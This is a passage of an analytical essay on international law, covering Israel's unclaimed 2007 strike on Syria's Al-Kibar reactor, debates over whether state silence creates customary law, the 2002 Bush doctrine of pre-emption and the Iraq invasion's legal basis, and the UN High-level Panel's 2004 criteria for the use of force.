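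Syria's account kept changing. Officials first said that air defences had driven the planes away, then that the bombs had fallen on open desert or an empty warehouse. The vice-president said that Israel had hit an Arab League agricultural centre, which the centre denied, and President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the target was an abandoned army base. Syria consistently denied that there was any nuclear facility. Weitz recounts that an interpreter's mistake at a UN disarmament meeting made a Syrian delegate seem to admit to one, and Syria issued a denial almost at once.

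Eight weeks after the strike, neither Iran nor any Arab government except Syria's had commented formally. A Russian deputy foreign minister had reportedly urged Syria to do no more than send the UN a letter of protest. North Korea's strong condemnation of the raid mostly made people more suspicious of North Korea.

The IAEA said on 15 September 2007 that it had no information about any undeclared nuclear facility in Syria. Its director general did not report allegations of a reactor to the Board of Governors until June 2008, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Inspectors visited the site that month, and Syria then stopped cooperating with the agency about it. In May 2011 the next director general, Yukiya Amano, concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared, and he repeated this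 finding to the Board in June, according to UN News' *Syria ‘very likely’ had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says* (2011).

Amano's finding supported Israel's suspicions but was not an endorsement of its strike. Arab News reported in June 2011 that Amano told the Board the case should have gone to the IAEA "rather than force being used". An undeclared reactor breaks inspection rules, but it does not prove that Syria had decided to build a bomb, let alone use one.

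### Can an unclaimed strike change the law?

The main authority for saying that it cannot is a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment about a different kind of intervention. Nicaragua had complained that the United States supported the Contra rebels and mined Nicaraguan ports. Several governments had recently helped rebels in other countries, and the Court asked whether this had created a general right to support an opposition whose cause seemed worthy.

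The Court answered in paragraph 207 of the judgment that it had not. A state that relied on a "novel right" might help change custom if other states shared its view, but the intervening governments had claimed no new right. American officials had sometimes justified intervention by citing another country's ideology or level of armaments, but the Court treated these justifications as statements of policy. It added that it had no authority "to ascribe to States legal views which they do not themselves advance".

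By this argument, other governments' silence about the 2007 strike on Al-Kibar was not consent, because Israel had asserted no legal right for them to accept. Netanyahu's remarks in 2018 do not change this, because they were about policy and made no legal claim.

Paragraph 207 concerns interference in another country's politics, and elsewhere in the judgment the Court expressly declined to say whether states may use force against an imminent attack. Extending the paragraph's reasoning to preventive strikes still seems sound, because the Court was applying a general test for customary law that it had already used in a case about the continental shelf.

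Under the Court's wording, other governments might conceivably supply the legal claim that an attacker withheld, because the belief in legality can come from "either" the states that act "or" those in a position to react. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is stricter and calls for acceptance by both groups. The difference could matter if many governments publicly defended an unclaimed strike as lawful. After the Al-Kibar strike, some members of the US House of Representatives proposed a resolution supporting Israel's right to self-defence, but the House never voted on it.

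Lederman, in *Question on 2007 Strike Against Syria and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2012), asked other lawyers whether covert action could ever create customary law. Marko Milanovic replied that custom has to form publicly and that the strike had no effect on the law for the time being, though later events might lead people to reinterpret it. Kevin Jon Heller quoted Ruys, who thought that the uncertain facts, Israel's failure to justify the strike and the lack of reaction by other states largely disqualified it as a precedent. Those who see a new right emerging use the same lack of reaction as their main evidence.

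### Heller and Chachko on silence

Chachko agreed that the missing justification made it hard to cite Al-Kibar in support of a new right, and warned against assuming that silent governments had consented. But the reactor was secret, military and close to Israel, so the argument that the strike was a last chance to stop an existential threat was more plausible than it had been for Osirak. Chachko wrote that the muted response could therefore suggest that some states might be open to a right to strike in such extreme circumstances.

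Heller objected the next day in *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2018), where "pre-emptive" means preventive. He relied on paragraph 207 and on the principle that silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances called for a reaction. In his view, no reaction is called for when the attacker gives no legal justification. He thought that the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of some 120 mostly developing countries, had kept quiet because its silence had no legal consequences. The movement had denounced preventive self-defence as recently as 2005, and Heller found it difficult to believe that it would have stayed silent if the attacker had openly claimed such a right.

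Chachko replied that the Commission's conclusion 10(3) also requires circumstances that called for a reaction, but does not limit them to cases where a state made a legal claim. The *Draft conclusions* give the example of a practice that affects the silent state's interests or rights, usually for the worse. Chachko argued that the bombing itself or Israel's admission in 2018 might qualify. She also pointed out that Heller was speculating about the movement's motives as much as anyone who read its silence as approval.

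Heller replied that governments cannot be expected to guess one another's legal opinions. Israel might have believed the strike was lawful, or it might have known it was unlawful and gone ahead anyway. He wrote that, at a minimum, states can acquiesce only in a rule that the acting state has specifically invoked.

Chachko has the better reading of the conclusion's text, since it would be odd if an air raid on another country called for no reaction until the attacker offered a legal justification. But she shows only that silence might count, and it remains unclear what the silent governments would have been accepting. It could have been a right to destroy any enemy's nuclear program, a much narrower right to destroy secret reactors built in breach of a treaty, or even Dinstein's theory that countries still formally at war need no fresh justification, since Syria and Israel had never made peace.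 Israel did not choose between these, so other governments cannot be said to have agreed to any one of them. The Commission's reason for putting conditions on silence also favours Heller. The conditions are meant to rule out inaction with causes unrelated to legality, and in 2007 there were many such causes.

Both of them wrote as if the Non-Aligned Movement had never commented on the 2007 attack. Andrew Garwood-Gowers, an Australian law professor, then pointed out in a comment below the Opinio Juris article that it had. At their summit in August 2012, the movement's leaders condemned the attack as "a flagrant violation of the UN Charter". In the same paragraph they welcomed Syria's cooperation with the IAEA, although the IAEA's Board had noted "with serious concern" in June 2011 Syria's refusal to discuss the site properly.

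The praise for Syria makes the paragraph look partly like a favour to a fellow member. It is still a legal judgment, though, and it supports Heller's guess about what the members thought of the law. Nearly every Arab government that had kept quiet in 2007 belonged to the movement. But the members made that judgment almost six years before Israel admitted bombing a reactor, so they evidently did not need an Israeli legal claim to object.

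In *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (Arms Control Law, 2013), the international lawyer Dan Joyner reached a different conclusion about the silence. He thought that the facts of 2007 "probably support general acquiescence", and that a right to make limited strikes of this kind was likely emerging but was not yet law. He said this was an impression and that he had not studied the record systematically. He also wrote that a new rule also requires *opinio juris* from the acting states, which is missing from Al-Kibar.

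Joyner wrote just after Israel struck missiles in Syria in May 2013, and he expected mostly silence about those strikes too. The Non-Aligned Movement's coordinating bureau condemned the strikes two days after they took place. Joyner dismissed quick statements of this sort as judgments of Israel in general. His suspicion is reasonable, but anyone who discounts the movement's protests for that reason has equal reason to doubt that its silences are considered legal opinions.

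### Why governments may have kept quiet

The muted reaction has at least five possible explanations. The simplest is approval. Daryl Kimball, the executive director of the Arms Control Association, suggested something close to this in Defense Daily's *Silence Signals World Approval Of Israeli Air Strike* (2008).

One explanation is secrecy. In the first weeks, governments did not know what Israel had hit or why, and even some Israeli experts doubted that the target was nuclear. This explains the silence of September 2007 well but the later silence less well, since the American government and the press had made much of the story public long before 2018.

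Syria's own misconduct may have mattered more as the facts came out. Syria had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then hidden a reactor from the inspectors, so few governments would have been eager to defend it. However, a government could have condemned both Syria's deception and Israel's bombing, as Amano more or less did. A government could also decline to defend Syria without accepting that a treaty breach entitles a neighbour to bomb.

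Syria's denial is another possible explanation for the muted reaction. In 1981, Iraq complained to the Security Council about the loss of an expensive, publicly known reactor. Syria complained about a violation of its airspace and said the bombs had hit nothing important. This gave sympathetic governments little to be indignant about, and a louder complaint would have drawn attention to the site. According to Chachko, the interviews published in 2018 show that Israel wanted a small, unacknowledged strike so that Assad could deny having a nuclear program and refrain from retaliating. Because Israel's silence helped make Syria's denial possible, it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

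Regional politics also discouraged criticism. Weitz notes that Syria's ties to Iran and its interference in Lebanon had alienated Sunni Arab governments. China, Russia, Japan and South Korea were taking part in delicate talks on North Korea's nuclear program and did not want a quarrel over what North Korea might have been doing in Syria. Chachko adds that the Assad government's atrocities in the Syrian civil war, and the Islamic State's later control of the area, made Syria's sovereignty an unattractive cause to defend. That may explain why the 2018 admission drew so little criticism, but the war began in 2011, so it cannot explain the muted reaction in 2007.

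The effect of a public claim is hard to measure by comparing the two raids, because so much else changed between them.

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's position | Announced the raid next day and pleaded self-defence within a week | Admitted in October 2007 to hitting a military target; gave no legal justification, even in 2018 |
| Status of the reactor | Declared and open to inspection | Undeclared |
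| Foreign supplier | France | North Korea |
| Target state's response | Brought a complaint to the Security Council | Denied having a reactor |
| United States | Voted to condemn | Implicitly encouraged the strike, according to accounts published in 2018 |

The two cases differ in five ways, so nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from Israel's silence. The closest thing to a controlled test came in March 2018, when Israel admitted the strike and the facts about the reactor had not changed. Criticism remained muted. This is only weak evidence against the idea that governments had held back criticism because Israel had not admitted the strike, since more than ten years had passed, Syria was at war, and Israel still made no legal claim for anyone to reject. The comparison supports the modest conclusion that bombing a foreign reactor does not automatically bring condemnation.

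### What a public claim does

Only a state that claims a strike as self-defence can meet its duty under Article 51 to report it to the Security Council. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that reporting is not a condition of lawful self-defence under customary law, but added that the absence of a report may be one sign of whether the state "was itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence". The British scholar Christine Gray drew a similar inference about Al-Kibar, suggesting that Israel may not have thought the legal argument plausible. The 2018 interviews weaken this inference by providing another motive for Israel's silence, the wish to avoid a war with Syria, though they do not show what Israel thought the law was.

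Claiming a strike also exposes the attacker's evidence to people who can check it. In 1981 the head of the IAEA took less than two weeks to refute Israel's statements about a secret laboratory under Osirak. Israel did not claim the 2007 strike on Al-Kibar at the time, so the agency had no Israeli case to examine, and by that November Syria was already dismantling what was left of the building. The IAEA did not reach an assessment until 2011, when it concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Israel probably had more to gain from scrutiny in 2007 than in 1981, because the inspectors ended up largely agreeing with it about the reactor. It might still have struggled to convince everyone at the time, since ABC News reported, according to Weitz, that some American officials had found the intelligence unpersuasive.

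An attacker that claims a strike also admits responsibility. In Resolution 487, the Security Council considered Iraq entitled to redress for the raid and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility for it. A state that suffers an unclaimed attack must first show who did it. Heller therefore goes too far when he writes that Israel's admission in 2018 has no legal implications whatsoever. The admission creates no new right to strike, but it would make it much easier for Syria to prove a claim for compensation, although explaining what it had lost would be awkward for Syria.

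Finally, a public claim puts pressure on other governments to take sides. Once a state has told the Security Council that it has a legal right to destroy a neighbour's reactor, governments that disagree have a reason to say so, because the claim might otherwise gain acceptance. If the attacker says nothing, other governments may not know what to object to. Alexandra Perina, a lawyer at the US State Department, describes this problem in a 2015 article excerpted in Just Security's *The costs of covertness (international law edition)*. In her example, a strike in East Africa kills someone linked to a terrorist group, and American officials decline to comment while other reports blame local rivals. Other states cannot easily tell whether the killing was lawful, or whether the killer is relying on a legal theory that would permit a strike on their own territory.

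The same pressure falls on the state that was hit. A leader whose enemy boasts of bombing the country may feel obliged to hit back, and Israel hoped to spare Assad that pressure. Openness is therefore better for the law but may be more dangerous for the people living nearby, and a government that stays silent for that reason is not necessarily trying to evade the law.

### Does secrecy respect the rule or weaken it?

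If a state hides an act because it knows the act was illegal, its secrecy suggests that it still accepts the rule. Craig Martin, replying to Lederman, argued that even if many states copied a covert practice, their continued secrecy would reflect the opposite of *opinio juris*. Heller thought that on this view the Al-Kibar strike could even count as evidence against a right to strike, though he did not go that far himself. The International Law Commission likewise holds that a breach need not undermine a rule, particularly when the state denies the breach.

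Aronsson-Storrier, in *Publicity in International Law-Making* (2020), doubts that secrecy reveals so much about a state's legal views. States also conceal operations to protect their methods, limit diplomatic tension or preserve trade, and Israel's motives in 2007 fit this pattern. If so, lawyers on both sides have read too much into Israel's secrecy by treating it as a confession of guilt or a claim of right.

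Lawyers also disagree about whether a secret act counts as practice once it is discovered. The Commission requires that other states know of the conduct, as they plainly did with Al-Kibar. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, concluded in 2000 that a secret act that comes to light probably does not count unless the state tries to justify it legally. Aronsson-Storrier proposes splitting the requirement in two, so that practice must be both publicly known and acknowledged. The Al-Kibar strike was publicly known within months, but Israel acknowledged it only in 2018 and still gave no legal argument for it.

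Even if secrecy doesn't change the content of the ban on force, it may weaken the ban in practice. Perina warns that concealment casts doubt on whether governments comply with the law, and in extreme cases could undermine the legal framework itself. Aronsson-Storrier observes that when states stay silent about a widely reported attack, they leave the debate to journalists, campaigners and scholars, none of whom can make customary law. After the Osirak strike, Israel offered a legal argument and governments rejected it on the record, which reinforced the ban. After the Al-Kibar strike, governments gave the ban no such support for five years, and then did so only in one paragraph of a summit document. Two specialists debating the point in 2018 had apparently not seen that document.

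## The Bush doctrine and the widening of imminence

On 20 September 2002 President George W. Bush's administration published a National Security Strategy that claimed a right to strike weapons programs early. Israel had made a similar argument in 1981, but to defend a raid it had already carried out. The United States made its claim in advance, against a class of enemies, and as a permanent member of the Security Council, so other governments had good reason to say whether they accepted it.

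### What the strategy changed

The White House made this claim in the strategy's fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*. It accepted that lawyers had often required an imminent threat before a first strike, usually "a visible mobilization of armies, navies, and air forces", but wrote that the United States must "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to its new enemies. It argued that terrorists and "rogue states" knew they would lose a conventional war, so they might use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons instead. They could hide these weapons, so a government that waited for a visible mobilization would get no warning of an attack.

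The administration called its policy pre-emption, but it also covered preventive war, as Brookings (2002) pointed out. Deeks writes that anticipatory self-defence requires near certainty that an attack is coming, and about when, where and by whom. The administration expressly gave up certainty about the time and place. In an introduction to the strategy, Bush also promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed", so it is doubtful that the policy required anyone to have planned an attack. According to an article in Just Security, the administration claimed a legal right to act even when the probability of an attack was "relatively low".

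The White House said that the United States would not use force against every emerging threat, and that it would improve its intelligence and consult its allies. It also said that nations should not use pre-emption "as a pretext for aggression". But it gave no test that another government could use to judge whether a threat was sufficient to justify pre-emption.

*The Myth of Preemptive Self-Defense* (O'Connell, 2002), published a month earlier, argued that such a policy would break with America's record. The American delegate at the 1945 conference that drafted the UN Charter had wanted a ban on force with "no loopholes". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States first established who was responsible, then reported its war in Afghanistan to the Security Council as self-defence against an attack that had already happened. The record is a little less consistent than O'Connell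 suggests, since President Reagan signed a directive in 1984 that newspapers described as allowing pre-emptive raids on terrorists. But that policy was mostly secret and concerned terrorist groups, while the 2002 strategy was public and also covered governments.

### Yoo's test

John Yoo, who worked in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel from 2001 to 2003, tried to reconcile the new policy with existing law. He argued that a government judging whether a threat is imminent should consider four things: how probable an attack is, whether that probability will grow so that the government must act while it still can, whether diplomacy is practical, and how much harm the attack would do. On this view, closeness in time is no longer a separate requirement, because it mattered in Webster's day mainly as a sign that an attack was likely and hard to stop in other ways.

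The test can rank a distant, unlikely attack above an imminent one. If a neighbour is massing troops and there is a 90 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 5,000 people, the expected loss is 4,500 lives. A distant government with a secret biological weapons program may have only a 2 per cent chance of ever attacking, but if the attack would kill a million people, the expected loss is 20,000. If the true probability is a tenth of one per cent, however, the expected loss falls to 1,000, and few intelligence agencies could tell these two probabilities apart. Webster's test at least concerned things that outsiders could sometimes see, such as soldiers boarding ships.

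A Justice Department opinion of October 2002 cited as a historical precedent Britain's attack on the French fleet at Mers-el-Kébir, Algeria, in July 1940. Britain feared that Germany would seize the fleet, and when the French refused its terms it opened fire, killing more than 1,200 men. France had not attacked Britain and was not about to. But Britain was already at war with Germany, so the case offers little support for starting a war in peacetime, and it predates the UN Charter.

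Others wanted to drop imminence altogether. A defence of the doctrine published by the Hoover Institution proposed a standard of "necessity", which also has four factors: the size of the threat, its likelihood, the alternatives, and consistency with the Charter. It then applied the standard to Iraq, beginning with the statement that Saddam Hussein's Iraq "possessed chemical and biological weapons". Investigators found no stockpiles of either after the invasion. Even a reasonable test of this kind can give the wrong answer if the government applying it has the facts wrong.

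Some people who did not support the Bush doctrine were also dissatisfied with Webster's formula. In the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), the political scientist Michael Doyle complained that existing law allowed a state to act early only when "nothing but a reflex action" was possible. He wanted standards that would produce better results than either that law or the Bush doctrine.

### The case for striking early

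The argument for preventive strikes assumes that deterrence will fail against some attackers, that an attack would do vast harm, that it may come without warning, and that intelligence is good enough to choose the right targets.

The White House argued that the Soviet Union had been cautious, and that the threat of retaliation was less likely to work on leaders who gamble "with the lives of their people". It considered terrorists who seek martyrdom and have no territory to lose even harder to deter. The argument is fairly convincing for terrorists but less so for governments. Saddam Hussein was reckless enough to invade two neighbours, yet in 1991 he did not use his chemical weapons against an American-led army that could have destroyed him. Supporters of the doctrine reply that a government could secretly give a weapon to terrorists and hope to escape blame. But that government would be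 giving its most valuable possession to people it did not control, and would risk its own survival if the weapon were traced.

The White House also worried that rogue states would use these weapons to stop the United States from defending its allies. This is more a fear of losing power than of being attacked, and the American philosopher Michael Walzer had rejected it as a reason for war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). European governments once defended preventive wars as a way to keep the balance of power, arguing that a rising rival was easier to fight early. Walzer objected that a rival's growing strength does not make it an aggressor. He would allow a first strike only if the enemy clearly intended to do harm, was actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if left alone.

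Walzer's rule is looser than Webster's, and Walzer used it to defend Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. The rule would not ordinarily justify a strike on a secret laboratory when there is no known plan of attack. Writing about Iraq in 2002, Walzer was more sympathetic to the Osirak raid, because attacking the reactor once it was running would have endangered so many civilians. He did not think this reasoning justified invading Iraq.

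The premise about vast harm is hard to deny, since a nuclear weapon in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people. But a large enough harm makes even a tiny probability look intolerable, so the argument would justify strikes on every nuclear power and every country that might become one. A government that Washington has named as an enemy could also use the argument against the United States, and it would have better evidence than most that an attack was likely.

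In *Preventive War* (2004), the American philosopher of law David Luban argued that a general right of preventive war would make wars far too common, because it would leave the decision to many fallible governments with old grievances against each other. He therefore proposed a narrower right for states that are themselves under threat from a rogue state, meaning one made dangerous by its militarism, violent ideology, record of violence and growing capacity. Like Yoo, Luban cared more about how probable an attack was than how soon it might come, but he wanted the probability to be high.

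Luban's proposal works only if governments can agree on which states are rogues. The White House's definition listed brutality at home, contempt for treaties, pursuit of weapons of mass destruction and sponsorship of terrorism, which other governments could at least investigate. It also required that rogue states "hate the United States", which makes the category useless to other governments.

The premise about warning seems to conflict with the premise about intelligence, because an enemy that can hide its preparations for an attack could presumably also hide the sites a preventive strike would target. Supporters can reasonably reply that a reactor or an enrichment plant is large and takes years to build, whereas a finished bomb fits in a truck, so a government may be able to find the program and later lose track of the weapon. But the plant is evidence of capability, not intention, and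 the years needed to build it also leave time for inspections and a request to the Security Council.

In 2002 the White House promised to build "better, more integrated intelligence capabilities", though its doctrine already relied on them. In the 2006 *National Security Strategy*, it admitted that the estimates of Iraq's stockpiles had been wrong. It added, correctly, that many analysts had underestimated Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War. When an intelligence agency misses some programs and imagines others, a government has reason to be afraid but little help in choosing a target. The eighteenth-century jurist Vattel accepted that a nation may anticipate an attacker. Eckert and Mofidi's *Doctrine or Doctrinaire* quotes his warning that a nation acting on "vague and uncertain suspicions" may itself become an unjust aggressor.

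### Twenty suspects

In a hypothetical example, a government suspects 20 countries of having nuclear weapons programs. Five of the programs are real, and one of those five would eventually lead to an attack. The government can't tell them apart, so it bombs all 20 countries. Fifteen strikes hit sites where nobody was building a bomb, four hit real programs in countries that would never have used the weapons, and one hits the future attacker. If the government knew which programs were real, it would bomb only five countries, but four of those strikes would still be unnecessary.

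Nineteen unnecessary strikes could be worth it if the attack would be terrible enough. Suppose that a strike kills 500 people and has a 10 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 50,000. Each strike then causes 5,500 deaths on average. Suppose also that the attack would kill 200,000 people, and that bombing the right program has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, since a determined government may rebuild in secret. On average, the 20 strikes cause 110,000 deaths and prevent 100,000, so the policy does slightly more harm than good. The second and third rows of the table show how easily this result changes.

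| Who strikes, and what | Strikes | Chance that each starts a war | Average deaths caused | Average deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, all its suspects | 20 | 10% | 110,000 | 100,000 |
| One state, all its suspects | 20 | 5% | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| One state, real programs only | 5 | 10% | 27,500 | 100,000 |
| Ten states, all their suspects | 200 | 5% | 600,000 | 400,000 |

In the last row, nine other governments use the same rule and have 20 suspects each. They are assumed to choose their suspects less accurately than the first government did, because their intelligence is poorer or because they add rivals they already wanted to weaken, and only three of their 180 suspects would ever have attacked. With the same 5 per cent chance of war, a rule that saves lives when one state uses it causes more deaths than it prevents when all ten do. If the nine chose as well as the first,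 deaths caused and deaths prevented would both grow tenfold, and a policy that was worthwhile for one state would be worthwhile for all ten.

The table leaves out the effects of fear. A government that expects to be bombed may hide its program, speed it up or attack first. In the second row, the policy saves a net 40,000 lives, but one extra war would kill more people than that.

The example therefore depends on several unknown numbers, most importantly the share of suspects who would attack, the chance that a strike starts a war, and the number of strikes by other governments that the doctrine would encourage. The last row should not count against the American doctrine if other governments would bomb their rivals whatever Washington said. If the attack would kill two million people, all four rows favour striking, which is why supporters keep stressing the size of the harm. Walzer would object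 to the whole exercise because it accepts killing people in 19 countries that were never going to attack for the sake of safety elsewhere.

A rule for only one state would avoid the last row, but other states have no reason to accept it as law. Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, favoured action against Iraq but wrote in August 2002 that it was not in America's interest to make pre-emption a principle available to every nation.

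### Who copied the doctrine and who refused it

That September, before the strategy appeared, President Vladimir Putin told the United Nations that Russia might strike Chechen fighters sheltering in Georgia's Pankisi Gorge. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Plan Likely to Further Isolate U.S*, American officials replied that Moscow must respect Georgia's territorial integrity. On the day the strategy came out, Russia's foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, reserved the right to act against the fighters under Article 51.

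A senior American official dismissed the worry that Russia or India would exploit the doctrine, telling a newspaper that the world community would "easily" recognise when a country was using it as a cover for naked aggression or had other ways to resolve the conflict. This standard is sensible, but it makes other governments the judges. Six months later, the United States invaded Iraq anyway after failing to persuade most of the UN Security Council to approve.

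Over the next few years, governments with very different interests used similar language:

- Jaswant Singh, a senior Indian minister, said in September 2002 that every country had a right to pre-emption.
- Australia's prime minister, John Howard, said that December that he would strike terrorists abroad if there were no other way to stop an attack. Several of Australia's neighbours protested.
- France, which opposed the Iraq war, mentioned the possibility of pre-emptive action against an explicit and confirmed threat in its military plan for 2003 to 2008.
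- Taiwan's defence minister said in October 2003 that he could not rule out pre-emptive attacks on mainland China.
- Iran's defence minister, Ali Shamkhani, suggested in August 2004 that the Americans had no monopoly on preventive operations. A North Korean official made much the same remark a few weeks later.
- After the massacre at a school in Beslan in September 2004, Putin said that Russia was seriously preparing preventive strikes on terrorists.

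The doctrine was easy to imitate, but it is less clear that these governments accepted it as law. Howard and the French were describing something close to ordinary anticipatory self-defence. The Iranian and North Korean remarks were threats aimed at Washington, so they are weak evidence that either country thought an American strike on its own nuclear sites would be lawful. Most of the others were talking about terrorists. Few governments claimed, as the White House had, a right to attack another state because of weapons it might one day use.

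Some governments rejected the doctrine outright. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, called the campaign against Saddam Hussein a military "adventure". The foreign ministers of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference, which had more than fifty member states, rejected pre-emptive force in June 2004. Spain had supported the United States in 2002, but its newly elected prime minister said in May 2004 that Iraq had proved that pre-emptive wars fail.

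Britain's refusal matters most because Britain fought beside the United States. In March 2003 the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that international law recognised no right to use force against a danger more remote than an imminent attack. He told Parliament the same in April 2004. The foreign secretary, Jack Straw, suggested to a parliamentary committee that a government facing a vaguer threat would almost certainly have time to consult the other permanent members of the Security Council in secret.

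### Why the case for invading Iraq rested on old resolutions

Iraq looked like the first use of the doctrine, and Eckert and Mofidi call it the test case. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, gave the argument its best-known form in September 2002 when she said, "We don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud." But when the United States, Britain and Australia reported the invasion to the Security Council on 20 March 2003, they relied mainly on resolutions the Council had already adopted rather than on that argument.

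1. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to reverse the invasion and restore peace in the area (Resolution 678).
2. In 1991 it set the terms of a ceasefire, which required Iraq to disarm under inspection (Resolution 687).
3. Iraq seriously violated those terms, which lawyers call a material breach.
4. The breach ended the protection that the ceasefire gave Iraq, so the permission of 1990 applied again.
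5. In November 2002 the Council found Iraq in material breach and gave it a final chance to comply, which the invading governments said it had wasted (Resolution 1441).

The Justice Department had worked out most of this argument before the Council adopted Resolution 1441. It compared the ceasefire to a treaty, which a state may suspend if another party commits a material breach, and to an armistice, after which fighting may resume if one side seriously violates the terms. It also suggested that the Council's 1990 permission to use force might apply even if Iraq had violated nothing, because the American president could decide what would restore peace in the area. Under that reading, a permission given to free Kuwait would have allowed attacks on Iraq indefinitely.

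The main dispute was over who could decide that the ceasefire had ended. France, Germany, China and Russia said that an invasion required another resolution. Eckert and Mofidi find this plausible because Resolution 1441 threatens "serious consequences" but does not use the phrase "all necessary means". The United States and Britain sought a further resolution but abandoned it when they could not get the votes. They said they had wanted it for political reasons and did not legally need it. Goldsmith had told Blair that there was a reasonable case for relying on the old resolutions, but that a new one would be safer.

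The old resolutions had several advantages over the doctrine. Britain could use them without accepting a right that its attorney general said did not exist. They also set a narrower precedent, since India could not cite a resolution about Kuwait to justify bombing Pakistan. And they gave cautious allies a legal justification to cite. *Letting the Exception Prove the Rule* (2003) notes that many American allies were reluctant to join military action without a reasonable one, and that a war would be difficult without bases and airspace in countries such as Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Germany.

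The invasion of Iraq is poor evidence of a customary right to strike preventively, because the invading governments relied chiefly on the Security Council's permission and not on a new right. Many people nonetheless remember the invasion as the Bush doctrine in action.

### The missing weapons

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear program. This did far more damage to the public case for war, which had depended on the weapons themselves, than to the argument about resolutions. That argument also rested on Iraq's promises to declare its past programs fully and cooperate with inspectors, and Iraq had often done neither.

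In the 2006 *National Security Strategy*, the White House accepted that the estimates of Iraq's weapons had been wrong, but put much of the blame on Saddam Hussein, who had deliberately left Iran unsure whether he had them. It said "his refusal to remove the ambiguity" had forced the United States to act. The case for prevention in 2002 was that an enemy was acquiring terrible weapons, but under this later argument an enemy's failure to prove that it has none is enough. Inspectors can help an honest government prove this, but the United States invaded Iraq even though they had been working there until days before.

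Later decisions show some of the loss of trust. In 2007 Israel asked Bush to bomb the reactor at Al-Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because his intelligence agencies, though confident about the reactor, could not confirm that Syria had a weapons program. His doctrine of acting before threats were fully formed had not required such firm evidence. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted against joining strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. Prime Minister David Cameron said in the debate that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. Those strikes would have responded to an attack that had already happened, so the distrust had spread well beyond preventive war.

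### The High-level Panel's answer

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan responded to the quarrel over Iraq by appointing a panel of 16 former ministers, diplomats and officials. They included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser to Bush's father, and Yevgeny Primakov, a former Russian prime minister. The panel published its conclusions in *A more secure world* (December 2004).

The panel accepted unilateral force against an imminent attack (paragraph 188) but not against a more distant threat, such as a hostile government acquiring the means to make nuclear weapons. It summarized the case for striking such threats early (paragraph 189) but said supporters should take that case to the Security Council, because if the Council refused, there would still be time for other strategies (paragraph 190).

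This argument overlooks that the last good chance to stop a threat may disappear long before the threat becomes imminent, which is the case Yoo's window of opportunity was meant for. The panel made a better argument in paragraph 191 of its report to the United Nations. It said that the world is full of perceived threats and that the risk to global order is too great for any state to strike preventively on its own authority: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." This argument, shown in the last row of the table, holds even if a particular strike would have been wise.

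Kirgis (2004), in *International Law and the Report of the High-Level U.N. Panel*, read the panel's answer as a clear rejection of the American claim, although the panel did not name the United States. But the panel agreed with Washington about much of the danger. It wrote of "nightmare scenarios combining terrorists, weapons of mass destruction and irresponsible States", and said the Security Council might have to act against them earlier and more decisively than in the past. It also admitted that the Council had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, and wanted to reform the Council so that governments would have less reason to bypass it.

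The panel then proposed five criteria of legitimacy, which it wanted the Council to consider whenever it decided on force:

1. **Seriousness of threat.** The threatened harm must be clear and serious enough to justify military force.
2. **Proper purpose.** The main aim must be to stop that threat, whatever other motives there may be.
3. **Last resort.** The Council must have explored every non-military option and have reasonable grounds to believe that none would succeed.
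4. **Proportional means.** The action must be the minimum necessary in scale, duration and intensity.
5. **Balance of consequences.** The action must have a reasonable chance of success, and its results must be unlikely to be worse than those of doing nothing.

The criteria concern whether the Council should use a power it already has. The panel hoped that individual governments would also adopt them, but a state that meets all five still needs the Council's permission or a valid claim of self-defence. They also help in judging unilateral strikes, because they separate objections that people often treat as one. It is doubtful that the invasion of Iraq was a last resort, since inspectors were still working and wanted more time, or that its means were proportional, since disarming a country does not always require overthrowing its government. Supporters of the war would dispute both points,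 and the panel conceded that its criteria would not settle arguments with "push-button predictability".

### What survived in 2005 and 2006

The panel wanted the Security Council and the General Assembly to adopt the five criteria in resolutions, and Annan supported the idea. The leaders at the UN's World Summit in September 2005 did not adopt them. In their outcome document, they reaffirmed that the Charter was "sufficient to address the full range of threats" to peace and that the Council had authority to order coercive action. They did not mention imminence or preventive self-defence.

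The wording favours the panel slightly, since it does not support the claim that new weapons require a new rule. But lawyers who disagree about Article 51 could both sign it, an American arguing that the article already allows early strikes and a Mexican that it requires an armed attack. Governments did agree with a different part of the panel's report, which said that the world has a responsibility to protect people from genocide and similar crimes, acting through the Council if force is necessary.

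In March 2006 the Bush administration wrote in a new *National Security Strategy* that the place of pre-emption "remains the same". It still did not rule out striking when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. But it used a milder tone, expressing a "strong preference" for diplomacy alongside allies and appealing to "long-standing principles of self defense" where it had earlier called for a change in the concept of imminence. RUSI's *Pre-emptive War and US Foreign Policy* judged that the new document entrenched pre-emption further. Stephen Hadley, who had succeeded Rice as national security adviser, conceded when he presented the strategy that "We need better intelligence", according to CBS News' *Bush Reaffirms Strike-First Policy*.

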